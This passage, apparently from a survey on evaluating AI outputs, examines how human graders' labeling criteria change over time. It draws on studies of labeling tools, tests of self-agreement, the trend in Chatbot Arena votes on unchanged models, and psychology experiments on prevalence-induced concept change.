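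Chang and colleagues found that Revolt produced high-quality labels without guidelines, but at a higher cost than traditional crowd labeling. They also found that it was more accurate and cheaper than a version in which the workers did not collaborate. The extra cost over traditional labeling is worthwhile mainly when the category's boundary is likely to move, because the person defining the category can reuse the groups each time she redraws it.

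Revolt offers this flexibility only on questions where workers disagree. Suppose every worker accepts a photograph of a cat in a clothing advertisement, so it gets a plain "cat" label. If the person who commissioned the work later decides to exclude advertisements, she has no group to remove and must go back to the photographs. New criteria like those people added in the EvalGen study often cause this problem, because nobody thought of them while labeling.

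### Changing the categories themselves

In many labeling projects, people change the list of categories as well as their judgment of which items belong in each one. *The Exploratory Labeling Assistant* (Bertini, 2018) describes how analysts who sort customer comments or social media messages typically start with a loose idea of which categories to use and refine it as they learn what the collection contains. Bertini compares this to concept evolution.

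For *DynamicLabels* (2024), Park, Ko and colleagues interviewed eight people who had built sets of categories from scratch for material such as receipts, chat messages and supermarket products. All eight called this one of the hardest parts of preparing training data. Even those who could consult existing datasets or experts needed several rounds of revision, and they had trouble getting useful feedback and deciding what to do with it.

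DynamicLabels gets the feedback from crowd workers, who first make up their own categories for the items and then label the items using the developer's list. The two main figures the developer sees are coverage, which is how many items the categories can describe, and conflict, which is how many items workers put in different categories.

Park and colleagues illustrate the system with a developer who wants to sort 200 photographs into forest, building, mountain, sea and street. The categories cover all 200 photographs, but workers disagree about 50 of them, most often over whether a photograph shows a building or a street. Some workers have suggested "city" for these. The developer tries out two revised lists. One covers only 190 photographs and leaves 20 disagreements, while the other covers all 200 and leaves 25. The developer has to decide whether ten photographs without a category are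 a worse problem than five more disagreements.

Over two days, sixteen machine-learning practitioners used DynamicLabels and a more basic crowd-labeling system on event fliers and photographs of natural scenes. They found that the crowd's feedback exposed weaknesses in their categories and gave them alternatives to borrow, and that the figures helped them notice conflicts they might have missed. This is good evidence that people will revise their categories when they can see where the categories fail, but not that the revised categories led to more accurate classifiers.

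In DynamicLabels, the labels also change for a different reason than the one Kulesza and colleagues studied. The developer may have had a stable idea of the difference between a building and a street, and changed the list of labels because other people couldn't apply it. Revolt also uses other people's disagreements to find ambiguity, though Park and colleagues note that Chang and colleagues tested it only on yes-or-no categories.

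### From a vague concept to a written definition

The most recent tool in this line of research is for concepts that change, and it uses the kind of AI classifier that now does much of the labeling. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025), in *Agile Deliberation*, interviewed five content moderation experts and studied 20 definitions that such experts had written for their work. The moderators usually looked at typical images first to work out a concept's scope, then searched for borderline images and refined the definition. They had trouble coming up with good borderline images and getting a classifier to follow the distinctions they had made.

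Agile Deliberation copies this process. The user starts with little more than a name, such as "healthy food". In the first stage, a language model proposes narrower concepts that might belong, such as fresh fruit, and others that might not, such as fried fast food. The user looks at images of each and decides whether to include it, exclude it or drop it. The result is a written definition, which also serves as the prompt for a model that classifies images.

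In the second stage, the system looks for images that the current definition doesn't clearly settle. A language model suggests searches for difficult cases, such as "salads with heavy mayo dressings", and the system groups the images it finds. It favors groups that have led to useful corrections before, but still tries groups it has rarely shown. Each batch focuses on one kind of ambiguity, such as how much creamy sauce a healthy dish can have. Older tools often choose the images for which a classifier's estimated probability is closest to 0.5. Wang and colleagues avoid this method because models that generate text about images can be very confident about cases that people find ambiguous, and unsure about cases that people find easy.

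The user labels the batch, sees how the classifier labeled the same images and why, and comments on the disagreements. A language model then writes several revised definitions. The system keeps the definition that best reproduces all the labels the user has given so far, and she can edit that definition by hand.

Using all the labels is a weakness in a tool built for changing concepts. Suppose a user accepts five salads with creamy dressing in the first round, but by the third she has decided that creamy dressing is unhealthy and rejects three more. If two definitions differ only in whether they allow creamy dressing, the one that allows it matches five of her labels and the one that forbids it matches three. The system will therefore tend to choose the definition she has just abandoned, unless she edits it.

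### What the nine users showed

Wang and colleagues tested the tool on nine people with no professional experience of content moderation. Each did two sessions of about 90 minutes, one with Agile Deliberation and one with "manual deliberation", in which they searched for borderline images and rewrote the prompt themselves. One session covered "healthy food" and the other covered "paid to play", a real moderation category for images that use unrealistic rewards as clickbait for online entertainment.

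Participants spent about 45 minutes developing a definition and then labeled 200 new images. The researchers used the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), to measure how well the classifier matched these labels. P is precision, the share of images accepted by the classifier that the participant also accepted. R is recall, the share of images accepted by the participant that the classifier also accepted.

The researchers compared each participant's classifier with two others, scoring all three against that participant's labels. One comparison classifier used only the short initial description. The other used a more detailed definition that a language model wrote without the participant's input.

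| Concept | Participant's tool | Short description | Automatic definition | Participant's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play | Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play | Manual | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food | Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food | Manual | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

With Agile Deliberation, the participants' definitions scored 10 or 11 points higher than the short descriptions on both concepts. With manual deliberation, they scored 8 points higher on one concept and 3 lower on the other. Recall fell by 17 and 15 points with Agile Deliberation, losses that Wang and colleagues call minor. The participants' definitions made the classifiers more selective, so they wrongly accepted fewer images but wrongly rejected more.

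In the two "healthy food" rows, the same short description matched one set of participants at 0.82 and the other at only 0.48. Wang and colleagues think the participants in the manual condition had a simpler idea of healthy food, closer to the model's own, which left little to gain from deliberation. That may be right, but participants labeled the test images after using their tool, so Agile Deliberation may also have complicated its users' ideas by showing them difficult cases for forty-five minutes. The tool may have helped create part of the gap it then closed. With only nine sessions per tool, spread over two concepts, differences between individual participants could also explain much of the result.

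Participants reported significantly less effort and stress with Agile Deliberation, and all nine preferred it. But they did not rate it significantly higher for how well they had expressed their ideas or how easily they could write a comprehensive definition. The best evidence that it helped them think comes from the interviews. People who searched for borderline images by hand often kept returning to one kind of difficulty, such as healthy food served with fried food. One said, "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions."

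Wang and colleagues didn't ask anyone to define the same concept with both tools, because people would carry the boundary they settled on in the first session into the second. This is a sensible precaution for sessions held close together. But the results from the nine experts in 2014 suggest that the boundary may not last, and Wang and colleagues didn't ask their participants to label the 200 images again a month later.

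### When the items change too

In all of these studies, the labeler's concept could change but the items stayed the same. The second session used the same 200 web pages. Agile Deliberation repeatedly rewrites its definition, but the images come from a fixed collection. A labeler who changes her mind can therefore relabel the items by the new standard and eventually finish.

People usually grade AI outputs to improve the system that produces them, so the labels on one batch help shape the next. Labeling web pages doesn't change the web in this way. Spam is a partial exception because spammers adapt to filters trained partly on labels, but they are trying to get past the filter, whereas a developer is trying to satisfy the grader.

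This makes groups less useful for keeping old decisions open. Suppose the support manager puts every reply that promises a refund date into one group and marks the group bad. The developer then fixes the prompt so that the model stops making such promises. The manager can still move the group if she changes her mind, but that will correct labels on replies the system no longer writes. The new prompt may also have produced vague replies about refunds, and she has no group for those yet.

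Acting on her early labels can also prevent her from changing her mind. She graded about forty more replies before she accepted the ones that asked for an order number. If the developer had used her first labels to tell the model never to ask for missing details, those forty replies would have contained no such questions, and she would have had no chance to notice that asking was the most useful answer. Her early standard would have stayed in the prompt. By contrast, a labeler who misjudges botanical gardens will keep coming across them and can still reconsider.

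## How much do verdicts on the same output change over time?

People who grade the same item twice, weeks apart, often contradict themselves. On difficult texts, crowd workers changed about a quarter of their labels within two weeks. Much of this is probably change in both directions, which largely cancels out over many graders, unlike a shift in one direction. On Chatbot Arena, the share of votes that rejected both answers from the same two unchanged models rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024.

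### Scatter and shift

Researchers can measure change by having a person grade the same items twice and comparing the labels, or by following many people's verdicts over months on something that stays fixed. Regrading indicates how reliable a single label is. A long series of votes can reveal changes too slow to see in one person's labels.

Suppose the support manager labels 20 replies and marks 14 good. A month later she labels them again without seeing her old labels, and changes four. If two go from good to bad and two from bad to good, she still has 14 good replies. If all four go from good to bad, she has 10. Either way, she agrees with herself on 16 of the 20, or 80 per cent, but she has become stricter only in the second case.

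Correcting for chance doesn't fix this. The usual correction is *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. When the manager's changes cancel out, chance agreement is 58 per cent and kappa is 0.52. When they all go toward "bad", chance agreement is 50 per cent and kappa is 0.60. A manager whose standard moved can therefore look more reliable than one whose changes cancelled out. Finding out whether a standard has moved requires counting the changes in each direction.

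### How to read an intraclass correlation

For scores on a scale, researchers often measure test-retest reliability with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between items rather than differences between grading sessions. The ICC is 1 if the manager gives every reply the same score both times, and about 0 if her two scores for the same reply differ as much as her scores for two different replies.

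Here she scores four replies out of 10, and then scores them again in two imaginary second sessions.

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Reply D | Average | ICC with first session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First session | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 | |
| Second session, stricter | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0.77 |
| Second session, scattered | 6 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 0.67 |

Every score moves by two points in both second sessions. The version of the ICC used here falls when her scores drop uniformly, but a reader still can't tell from it which kind of change occurred. An ordinary correlation would miss the change in the stricter session entirely, because the replies keep their order and spacing and the correlation would be a perfect 1.

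The ICC also depends on how much the items vary in quality. If her first scores had been 6, 7, 8 and 9, the same two-point drop would have given an ICC of 0.45. ICCs from a study with very mixed items therefore aren't comparable with those from a study where all the items were about equally good.

Zhang and colleagues had 63 scientists each rate the same research idea twice and reported an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.59 for overall quality. They calculate that one scientist's score would have to change by about 4.4 points on a 0-to-10 scale before anyone could be confident that the change wasn't noise.

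### How often people agree with their earlier selves

Researchers who build datasets usually check whether labelers agree with each other, but seldom whether the same labeler gives the same answer twice. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported self-agreement, over half of them on machine translation. Where the timing was clear, labelers had mostly relabeled the items in the same session, so they might have remembered their first answers.

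A later version of the paper includes its own test, in which sixteen crowd workers labeled 200 texts twice, two weeks apart. They decided, for example, whether a text was offensive, or whether one statement followed from another. Workers gave the same label both times on 74.2 per cent of the texts. Two different workers agreed on 66.7 per cent, so a worker's earlier label predicted their later one only slightly better than another worker's label did.

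The researchers deliberately chose texts on which earlier labelers had disagreed, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary texts. But a few careless workers can't explain the figure, because each of the sixteen agreed with themselves on between 67.5 and 81.5 per cent of the texts.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use self-agreement to find out why labels vary. They expected people to be consistent on texts that are a matter of opinion and inconsistent on texts that are ambiguous. Two researchers sorted the contested texts into "subjective", "ambiguous" and "straightforward", but they often disagreed on the categories, which also didn't predict how stable the labels were. Low self-agreement alone is therefore not enough to explain why labels vary.

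Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, had 22 German speakers fluent in English label 96 texts for hate speech twice, two to eight weeks apart. The annotators gave the same label both times in 74.5 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.49. Longer gaps didn't make them noticeably less consistent, although earlier work had found that consistency falls over the first days and weeks.

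Individual scores in this experiment ranged from 20 to 91.6 per cent. Someone answering yes-or-no questions at random would score about 50, so the lowest score is hard to attribute to ordinary carelessness. The researchers shuffled the order of the two answers, and a person who mixed them up in one session could have scored that low.

The researchers also compared the majority verdicts on each text across rounds, and these matched 88.4 per cent of the time. This is consistent with many of the individual changes being random, since a shift shared by most of the group would have changed the majority verdict.

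### When verdicts hold but reasons change

People can be much more consistent over time than the 75 per cent self-agreement on hard texts suggests. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person sorted news articles by topic twice, with self-agreement of about 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people's ratings of how similar two AI answers were stayed stable after a substantial delay, even with the answers in reverse order. But neither judgment depends on the rater's idea of a good answer.

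Rios, Fischer and Ebling (2026), in *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?*, studied a task closer to the shop manager's. Audio description tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. Two professional describers, one for German and one for Italian, graded scripts by human professionals and two AI systems without knowing who or what wrote them. They gave each script up to five stars and tagged its errors from a list of 24 types.

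When the German and Italian describers graded some of the scripts again, their star ratings were fairly steady, with kappas of 0.80 for the German describer and 0.72 for the Italian. Their error tags were much less consistent. Agreement was reasonable for bad grammar, but the kappa for "contextual gap" was 0.04, hardly better than chance.

The star ratings stayed steady partly because the scripts ranged from professional work to poor machine output, and verdicts are easier to repeat when the differences are large. Even so, a describer could give a script the same two stars twice while naming different faults.

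Verdicts can also change in a pattern without becoming stricter or more lenient. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into passages and label each passage with one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The passages began in much the same places each time, but the labels agreed poorly (kappa 0.17 to 0.29).

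The expert had designed the seven labels, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the changes. In two of the myths, the expert started the same function one step earlier or later than before about twice as often as chance would produce. Comparing how many passages got each label could easily miss this kind of change. But the result comes from a single reader, and Shvets designed the test for this pattern after noticing it.

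### Do relative verdicts hold up better?

A moving threshold should leave relative verdicts largely unchanged, but they can still vary at random. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two AI answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one that drew on stored information about the person and one that did not. Ten participants rejudged 75 of the pairs three days later, with their earlier choices hidden.

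The graders preferred the same answer both times in 51 of the 75 pairs, or 68 per cent. They repeated their choice 74 per cent of the time when they had first called one answer "much better", but 59 per cent of the time when they had called it "slightly better", which is not far above chance. The researchers therefore tested their preference model only on the strong preferences.

The people in this study judged answers to their own questions, which should have made them well-informed judges. Even so, they often changed their minds in three days when two answers were close. The study can't show whether relative verdicts are less reliable than absolute ones, because nobody gave both kinds on the same answers. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people ranked the sections of research papers by their contribution in two rounds, and the rankings were very similar, with a rank correlation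 of 0.89. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, reached 0.95, but the paper warns that consistent judgments aren't necessarily accurate.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines datasets of verdicts used to train models, looking for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. In one dataset, PRISM, the typical person gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. Some of the differences may have been justified because the prompts were not identical, so this is weaker evidence than having people rate the same output twice.

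A few people's verdicts can also appear to shift together. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored how subjective some texts were, then scored them again later. Each person's second scores correlated more closely with the other's second scores (0.68) than with their own first scores. They seem to have converged on a standard that neither started with.

But the researchers had chosen many of the texts because their first scores were far apart. When scores differ that much, one is often extreme by chance, so scoring the texts again tends to bring the scores closer together even if nobody's standard has changed. Showing that graders' standards shifted together would take many more graders and a fixed reference for comparison.

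### A million votes on unchanged models

Chen and colleagues looked for such a shift in the public voting records of Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site write their own prompts, vote between two models' answers, and see the models' names only after voting.

Chen and colleagues excluded model names such as "gemini-pro", which can later refer to a newer version. They kept 33 dated versions that vendors publish as fixed, such as gpt-4-0314, and 73 models with publicly released weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of unchanged models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

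However, nobody on Arena graded the same output twice. The models were fixed, but visitors brought new prompts and read new answers every time, so the study can show that people's standards changed only if it rules out the possibility that the answers got worse.

In symbols, a voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls short of her acceptance threshold:

max(q_a, q_b) < r

Suppose a grader can vote for the better of two answers or reject both, and she thinks they deserve 6 and 5 out of 10. If her threshold is 5.5, she votes for the better one. If her threshold rises to 6.5, she rejects both. She also rejects both if her threshold stays at 5.5 but she reads more closely, finds more mistakes, and lowers her scores to 5 and 4. Or the answers themselves may have become worse, because people are asking harder questions or a vendor is running the same model with different settings.

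To separate time from the quality of the models, Chen and colleagues estimated the equation

both bad = α_p + β × months + error

in which α_p is a separate constant for each pair of models. It absorbs how good the two models are, so that β captures only how votes on the same pair change over time. They found that β was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, while the average share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1 per cent.

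Fourteen pairs received at least fifty votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen between the two periods, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall. This comparison, which uses no regression, implies a similar increase of about 1.5 points a month.

Across all the models on the site, including new ones, the share rose only slightly, from 19.4 per cent in May 2023 to 20.6 per cent in August 2024. But the models had improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 per cent against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Better answers and harsher voters roughly offset each other, so neither change is visible in the overall share.

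A single grader would struggle to detect a shift this slow in her own labels. Suppose the manager regrades 100 replies and changes 25 labels. For the shift to be statistically significant, at least 18 of the 25 changes would have to go in the same direction, which is a net shift of at least 11 points. At Arena's pace, a shift would take more than six months to become that large.

### The ranking stayed put in 2024

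The additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one of the answers, while the share of ties didn't change. This would also happen if voters had become careless and were voting more or less at random, so Chen and colleagues checked whether voters could still tell the models apart. They rated each model by its wins and losses, then calculated how often the higher-rated model won when the voter picked one of the two answers.

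In 2024, the stronger model won 66.5 per cent of these votes, with a monthly trend of 0.00 points (standard error 0.13). Its share could plausibly have moved by up to 1.9 points either way over the 7.4 months of data from that year. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points in the same months, but when voters did pick an answer, they were as likely as before to pick the stronger model's.

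In 2023, when there were few votes and a small set of early models, the stronger model's share of these votes fell as much as 9.4 points below its May level. The evidence that relative verdicts are stable comes from 2024, which accounts for 92 per cent of the votes.

A stable average could also hide changes in particular pairs. If voters started to care more about accuracy and less about style, some models would win more often and others less, but the average might stay the same. The result is therefore consistent with a moving threshold, but it doesn't rule out that people's criteria changed as well.

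### Returning voters and newcomers

Arena's crowd changed over time, which alone could have made votes harsher, for example if enthusiasts came first and skeptics later. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each voter's earlier and later votes, using an identifier that Arena derives from the voter's network address. They found 24,508 identifiers with votes on unchanged pairs at least a month apart. Within these identifiers, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month.

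A stricter test included only identifiers that had voted on the same pair of models more than a month apart. The rise was 2.30 points a month, but this estimate is much less precise because it is based on only 11,642 votes.

Later newcomers were also harsher. Chen and colleagues took only the first recorded vote from each identifier and found that, for the same pair of models, the chance of a "both are bad" vote rose by 1.25 percentage points with each later month of arrival. A newcomer in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers than one in May 2023.

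The shift is criteria drift in the strict sense only if the grading itself caused it. Newcomers hadn't yet voted on Arena, so something elsewhere must have raised their standards. Among returning voters, controlling for how many votes they had already cast reduces the monthly rise from 1.90 to 1.50 points. That 0.4-point difference is the part most likely to be criteria drift, and most of the rise seems to have other causes.

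However, an identifier doesn't always correspond to one person. Several colleagues can share a network address, and one person can have different addresses at home and at work. Someone who had voted for a year and then changed internet provider would look like a newcomer. Some of the harshness attributed to newcomers may therefore come from experienced voters, which would make it harder to tell whether people became pickier on Arena or were already picky when they arrived.

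### Were the prompts, the models or the website to blame?

Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on many subsets of the votes to see whether anything other than the voters could explain the rise. The table shows some of the results.

| Votes included | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) | Average share of "both are bad" (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| All unchanged pairs | 1.71 | 17.1 |
| Easy, single-question prompts in English | 1.30 | 14.7 |
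| Prompts that many people entered | 1.61 (not significant) | 11.1 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 | 13.0 |
| Models with published weights | 2.12 | 23.2 |
| Models with stable answer length | 1.16 | 11.9 |
| Within periods between major website changes | 2.61 | 17.1 |
| Within periods between any website changes | 1.03 | 17.1 |

The main worry about prompts is that people may have asked harder questions as they learned what AI could do. Arena's operators had used a language model to tag every prompt for features such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. Adjusting for these tags, the prompt's language, and whether it involved code or math lowered the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.63 points.

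The voting log contains no text, so nobody can check whether two prompts with the same tags were equally hard. Comparing votes on identical prompts would be much more convincing. The closest available test uses prompts that many people entered, but it has too few votes to give a clear answer.

Chen and colleagues also estimated that, under the usual assumptions, unmeasured differences between prompts would have to be 36 times as strong as the measured ones to explain away the trend. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the measured features explain only about 2 per cent of the variation in votes within a pair. Under a more pessimistic assumption about how much a complete description of the prompts could explain, the trend falls to about 1 point a month but stays positive.

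Vendors can also change the hidden instructions a model receives, or limit the length of its answers, without changing the model. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this by testing whether answer length stayed stable, and only eight of 40 models passed. Answers from gpt-4-0125-preview became about 4 per cent shorter each month. Some of these trends may reflect the questions people asked, but they make it less certain that a model described as "unchanged" really was.

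The rise was smaller, at 1.16 points, when both models had stable answer lengths. But voters chose "both are bad" less often for these models to begin with. Relative to the average share of such votes, the rise was about a tenth per month, the same as for the whole sample. Changes in how vendors ran the models therefore don't seem to explain much of the rise.

The website's code is public, and its developers changed the voting page 56 times in this period, including eleven larger changes. If a new layout had made the "both are bad" button more tempting, that button's share of votes should have jumped on those dates. The share moved by an average of 1.6 points, up or down, at the larger changes, the same as on comparison dates without a large change.

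However, the estimated trend depends on how one divides the time between changes. It is 2.61 points a month within periods between larger changes and 1.03 within the much shorter periods between any changes. The direction of the shift is well established, but the headline figure of 1.71 makes its speed look more certain than it is.

### Removing the trend with frozen pairs

If voters became stricter about everything, the votes on one model should predict the votes on another. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 unchanged models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they measured the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes on all the unchanged pairs without that model, and subtracted this rise from the votes on the model's own pairs.

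Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes on a model's own pairs rises from 18 to 23 per cent between January and April, and the share on all the other unchanged pairs also rises by five points. Subtracting that rise leaves the model at 18 per cent. Without the comparison, the votes would suggest that the model has become worse.

Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse, at an average of 1.40 points a month. After it, the average was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant upward trend, and one had a significant downward trend.

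This is strong evidence that the shift affected the models about equally. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the subtraction removes anything that affects all pairs alike, whether stricter voters, harder prompts or a new layout. The evidence that voters changed comes from the other tests. The cause may not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether a particular model has got worse, since the correction works either way. Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed prompts with fixed answers would be a stricter reference, because even a frozen model receives new questions.

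### What the votes cannot tell

Arena votes don't come with reasons, so nobody can tell whether voters raised their threshold or began to read more carefully. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the old votes. If the threshold rose, the early votes were right by the standard of the time, but if people began to read more carefully, some early voters missed faults. Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws to tell the two apart.

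A new criterion would also look the same in the voting log. If voters began to reject answers for being too long, they might reject both answers in many pairs, and the log would show a rise in "both are bad" votes without any sign that the criterion was new. The nine people in the EvalGen study could explain how their criteria had changed, but Arena has no explanations from its hundreds of thousands of voters.

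Its voters also chose to visit a site for comparing AI models, so they may follow AI progress more closely than most customers or employees who grade AI outputs. A support manager who uses one model all year might not become stricter at the same pace.

The data end in August 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. The shift can't continue at 1.71 points a month indefinitely, because voters would reject every answer from a typical unchanged pair within about four years. Either the shift slows at some point or the early figures overstate it, and finding out which would take newer votes on unchanged models.

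## Why do criteria change, and is the new criterion better?

People who grade AI outputs sometimes change their criteria because they learn something from an output, and sometimes because they get used to what the system produces. Psychologists have found in experiments that people's standards shift with what they have recently seen, though mostly in tasks much simpler than grading replies. Studies of AI grading show people responding to cases they hadn't foreseen, but don't rule out other explanations. A changed criterion may therefore be better or worse than the old one. Graders can check a new criterion by asking whether they would apply it to another system's outputs without knowing where they came from.

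### An output shows a case nobody foresaw

The shop manager had no rule about refund dates until a reply promised a customer one. Her values hadn't changed, and she would have objected to such a promise on the first morning if someone had shown her one. Her list was incomplete because she couldn't imagine every way a reply might go wrong.

The new criteria in the EvalGen study seem to be of this kind, since people wanted to add them when they saw a new type of bad output. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teaching, where instructors often update their rubrics as they grade more assignments and learn which errors are common.

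Experts do the same. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, one dietitian responded to imprecise wording by requiring answers to use "high", not "likely high", for added sugar above 20 per cent of the recommended daily value. She presumably knew what counts as high before the study began, but she hadn't foreseen a hedged answer.

If criteria changed only because graders met cases they hadn't foreseen, the criteria would change when new kinds of output appeared and settle once the outputs stopped being surprising. Reading 200 similar replies would have little effect, but a new model could make the criteria change again.

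However, reading outputs can also make people overlook concerns. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about whether the AI should ask the user follow-up questions. Afterwards, they wrote or revised an average of only 0.6. They may have kept their earlier criteria, but the researchers suggest that seeing concrete answers may have narrowed people's focus. Graders who write their criteria only after reading outputs may miss issues that don't come up in those outputs.

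### Recognizing a bad output before knowing why

One participant in the EvalGen study said that people "know a bad output when they see it". Another, P5, felt EvalGen hadn't found a good check for one criterion but was "lost at what would be a good implementation." Shankar and colleagues think some of the mismatch between people's grades and EvalGen's checks came from tacit criteria, which participants applied without putting them into words.

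Suppose the manager marks a reply bad because something about it bothers her. Twenty replies later she realizes that it blamed the customer for the mix-up, and she adds "does not blame the customer" to her list. The list has changed, but her first label was already right by her own standard, and she would grade the early replies the same way if she reread them. A developer who compared versions of her list would find drift that never affected her verdicts.

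The professional describers studied by Rios and colleagues come close to this pattern, because they gave scripts similar star ratings both times but tagged different faults. This suggests that when a person's reasons change but her verdict doesn't, the reason she writes down may be a guess about her own reaction, and a judge prompt built on that guess may fail on the next batch.

Recognition can't be the whole explanation either, because people sometimes change the verdict itself. Participants in the EvalGen study went back and changed some of their grades, and P2 and P8 wanted to accept outputs of a kind they had earlier rejected.

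### Standards that follow what people have seen

In the 1960s, two psychologists proposed that people judge things against whatever else they have encountered. Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, as Chen and colleagues summarize it, holds that a person compares each new thing with a reference level that pools her past experience. When the things she sees improve, the reference rises and an unchanged thing looks worse. Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory holds that the label a person gives something depends on where it sits among the others she has seen. A common way to write it is:

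judgment = w × range position + (1 − w) × rank position

The range position is where the item falls between the worst (0) and the best (1). The rank position is the share of other items it beats. The weight w sets how much each position matters, and one half is a reasonable starting point.

Suppose the manager reads the same reply, which deserves 6 out of 10, in two batches. The replies in Monday's batch deserve 2, 4, 5, 6 and 10, and those in Friday's deserve 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The reply is halfway between the worst and the best on both days, so its range position stays at 0.5. It beats three of the four other replies on Monday but only one on Friday, so its rank position falls from 0.75 to 0.25. Weighting the two positions equally gives a judgment of 0.625 on Monday and 0.375 on Friday. If she passes anything above 0.5, the reply passes on Monday and fails on Friday. Helson's theory gives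 the same result because the batch average rises from 5.4 to 7, which puts the reply above average on Monday and below it on Friday.

Some graders deliberately base a criterion on the outputs they are grading. P3 in the EvalGen study wanted a criterion for length and planned to plot the word counts of a batch to see whether unusually long or short outputs had other faults, such as rambling. This is a sensible way to find a limit, but the limit depends on this system's outputs, so if every reply rambled, a rambling reply wouldn't stand out.

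### When bad examples become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) tested what happens to a category when its members become scarce. In their first study, 21 students saw 1,000 dots one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some of the students. By the last 200, those students were calling dots blue that they would have called "not blue" at the start. The students who saw a steady mix judged the dots the same way throughout.

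The effect persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would "definitely decrease", when they told people to be consistent, and when they also paid them for being consistent. It appeared whether blue dots became rarer gradually or suddenly. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, people became less willing to call a dot blue.

Two further studies used harder judgments. In one, people judged whether each of 800 computer-generated faces was a threat, and as threatening faces became rare, they began to see milder ones as threats. In the last study, people played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 proposed experiments. After unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Of the seven studies, this is the closest to grading AI outputs, because people read text and judged whether it met a standard of acceptability.

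A developer who fixes a system's worst faults creates the same conditions. Bad replies become rare, and the manager starts to label replies bad that she would have passed before. The share of replies she labels bad then falls by less than the system has improved, or doesn't fall at all. Similarly, the models on Chatbot Arena got much better, but the share of "both are bad" votes stayed about the same. Levari and colleagues suggest that such shifts in standards can keep people who work to reduce a problem from noticing their own success.

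The opposite should happen with a poor system. If faults are very common, "bad" should shrink to cover only the worst of them, and the manager will become more lenient without deciding to. Telling her to be consistent may not help, since it didn't help the students. P8 stayed consistent with earlier grades, but P8 had noticed the conflict, whereas the students were presumably unaware that their idea of blue had changed.

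Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that this effect depends on whether people get feedback. Earlier research on searching for rare targets had shown the reverse effect. In a simulated baggage check, for example, people missed far more guns and knives when the share of bags containing one fell from 50 to 2 per cent. Lyu and colleagues suspected that feedback explained the difference, so they had people judge 600 dots while being told after each answer whether it was correct, and 600 without being told. In both halves, the share of blue dots dropped from 50 to 10 per cent.

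Once blue dots became rare, the 51 people in the analysis called more of the ambiguous dots blue if they got no feedback, and fewer if they did. Lyu and colleagues think that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, and compensate, while people with feedback notice that a growing share of their mistakes are false alarms, and become cautious. A second experiment, with 48 people judging how rounded a shape was, gave the same result with feedback. Without feedback, the category widened only for people who had not already done the half of the experiment with feedback, so the feedback seems to have had a lasting influence.

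People who grade AI outputs usually get no feedback of this kind, because nobody has a more authoritative answer than their own. Lyu and colleagues could provide it only because they had defined half of the color range as blue. Somebody could correct the manager on some criteria, such as whether a reply matches the shop's return policy, but she is the authority on politeness, so her standard for it can shift with the replies she sees. A tool such as EvalAssist shows a judge's verdicts beside the person's own, and these look like feedback but may be wrong.

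The dots and faces, though, each varied along a single scale that the researchers controlled, whereas a reply to a customer email can be accurate but rude. The experiments make it likely that graders' thresholds move with the quality of what they read, but they don't show by how much.

### Preferences made while choosing

All of this assumes that the grader has a standard, even if it moves or she can't describe it. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no ready-made preference to report, and build one when somebody asks.

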